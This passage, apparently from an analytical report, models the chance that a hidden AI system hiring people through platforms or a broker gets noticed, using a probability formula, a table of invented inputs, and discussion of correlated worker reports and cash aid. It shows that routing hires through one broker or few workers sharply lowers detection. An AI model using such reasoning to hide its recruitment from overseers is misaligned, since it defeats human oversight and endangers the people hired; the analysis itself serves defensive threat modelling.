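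Results for whole villages also depend on the kind of aid. Crost, Felter and Johnston found in a 2016 study that regular cash transfers in the Philippines reduced conflict and insurgent influence. Their 2014 study, *Aid Under Fire*, found that an infrastructure programme there increased fighting, probably because insurgents tried to sabotage it.

These studies support regular payments over one-off grants, but they probably overstate what cash could do against a hidden AI employer. A man who joins a militia has to leave his farm, so a better farm gives him something to lose. He can take a photograph in ten minutes and keep farming. Cash might still help him refuse an errand that seems wrong, but it won't make him suspicious of one that seems innocent, as the job in the fuel station example does to almost everyone who does it.

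### Estimating the chance that someone notices

A simple formula shows how channel checks and workers' reports combine. Let *c* be the share of hires that pass through a checked channel, such as a platform that identifies clients. Let *d* be the chance that a check there exposes the hire, and *r* the chance that the worker reports it. One hire goes unnoticed if the check fails to expose it, which has probability 1 − *cd*, and the worker stays silent, which has probability 1 − *r*. The chance that *k* hires all go unnoticed is therefore

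((1 − *cd*)(1 − *r*))^*k*

The cases below all assume 50 hires, each with a 5% chance that a check exposes it. All the inputs are invented because nobody has measured them.

| Case | *c* | *r* | Calculation | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly checked platforms | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 − (0.955 × 0.99)^50 | 94% |
| Collapsed economy, separate hires | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 − (0.995 × 0.999)^50 | 26% |
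| Collapsed economy, one broker | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 − 0.995 × 0.999^50 | 5% |

The broker's row is different because the channel check applies once, to the broker, while each of the 50 workers can still report.

The number of separate channel checks affects the chance of notice most, followed by the share of hires that they cover. The chance is 94% in the first case. Changing one input at a time lowers it to 42% if one broker makes all the hires, to 53% if the share of checked hires falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and to 90% if workers report a tenth as often. An employer that has to pass a check 50 times will probably fail at least once, even if the check catches only one hire in 20.

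The priorities change when there is a broker. Checking him every time, instead of one time in ten, raises the chance of notice only from 5% to about 10%. Raising the workers' reporting rate from 0.001 to 0.01 raises it from 5% to 40%. If the broker had a one in five chance of becoming suspicious and telling somebody, it would rise from 5% to 24%. One broker is easier to reach than 50 workers, though he also has the most to lose.

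The formula overstates the chance that at least one worker will report the job, because workers' reports are not independent. People hired for the same job hear the same story, and if it convinces one of them, it will probably convince the rest. Suppose one story in ten is unconvincing and each worker who hears it reports with probability 0.1, while the other nine stories lead to no reports. The average reporting rate is still 0.01, but the chance of at least one report from 50 workers is only about 10%, compared with 39% if they decided independently. Channel checks can also fail together, since a front person who satisfies one platform will often satisfy the next.

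The formula does not include developer limits or cash aid. A hiring rule that works prevents the first hire, and cash aid lets more people refuse, so the employer has to approach more of them to fill 50 places. Some of those who refuse might report the offer, which would raise the chance of notice, but there is no data to estimate by how much.

An employer that is noticed may also not be stopped. A report may sit among hundreds of false ones, and a platform may suspend one account while the employer opens another. Even in the first case, the chance that anyone has noticed doesn't pass one half until the 13th hire, when 12 people may already have finished their work. If the employer needs only three workers, as in the JURIST commentary's surveillance example, the chance that anyone notices is about 15%, even if nine in ten hires go through checked platforms.
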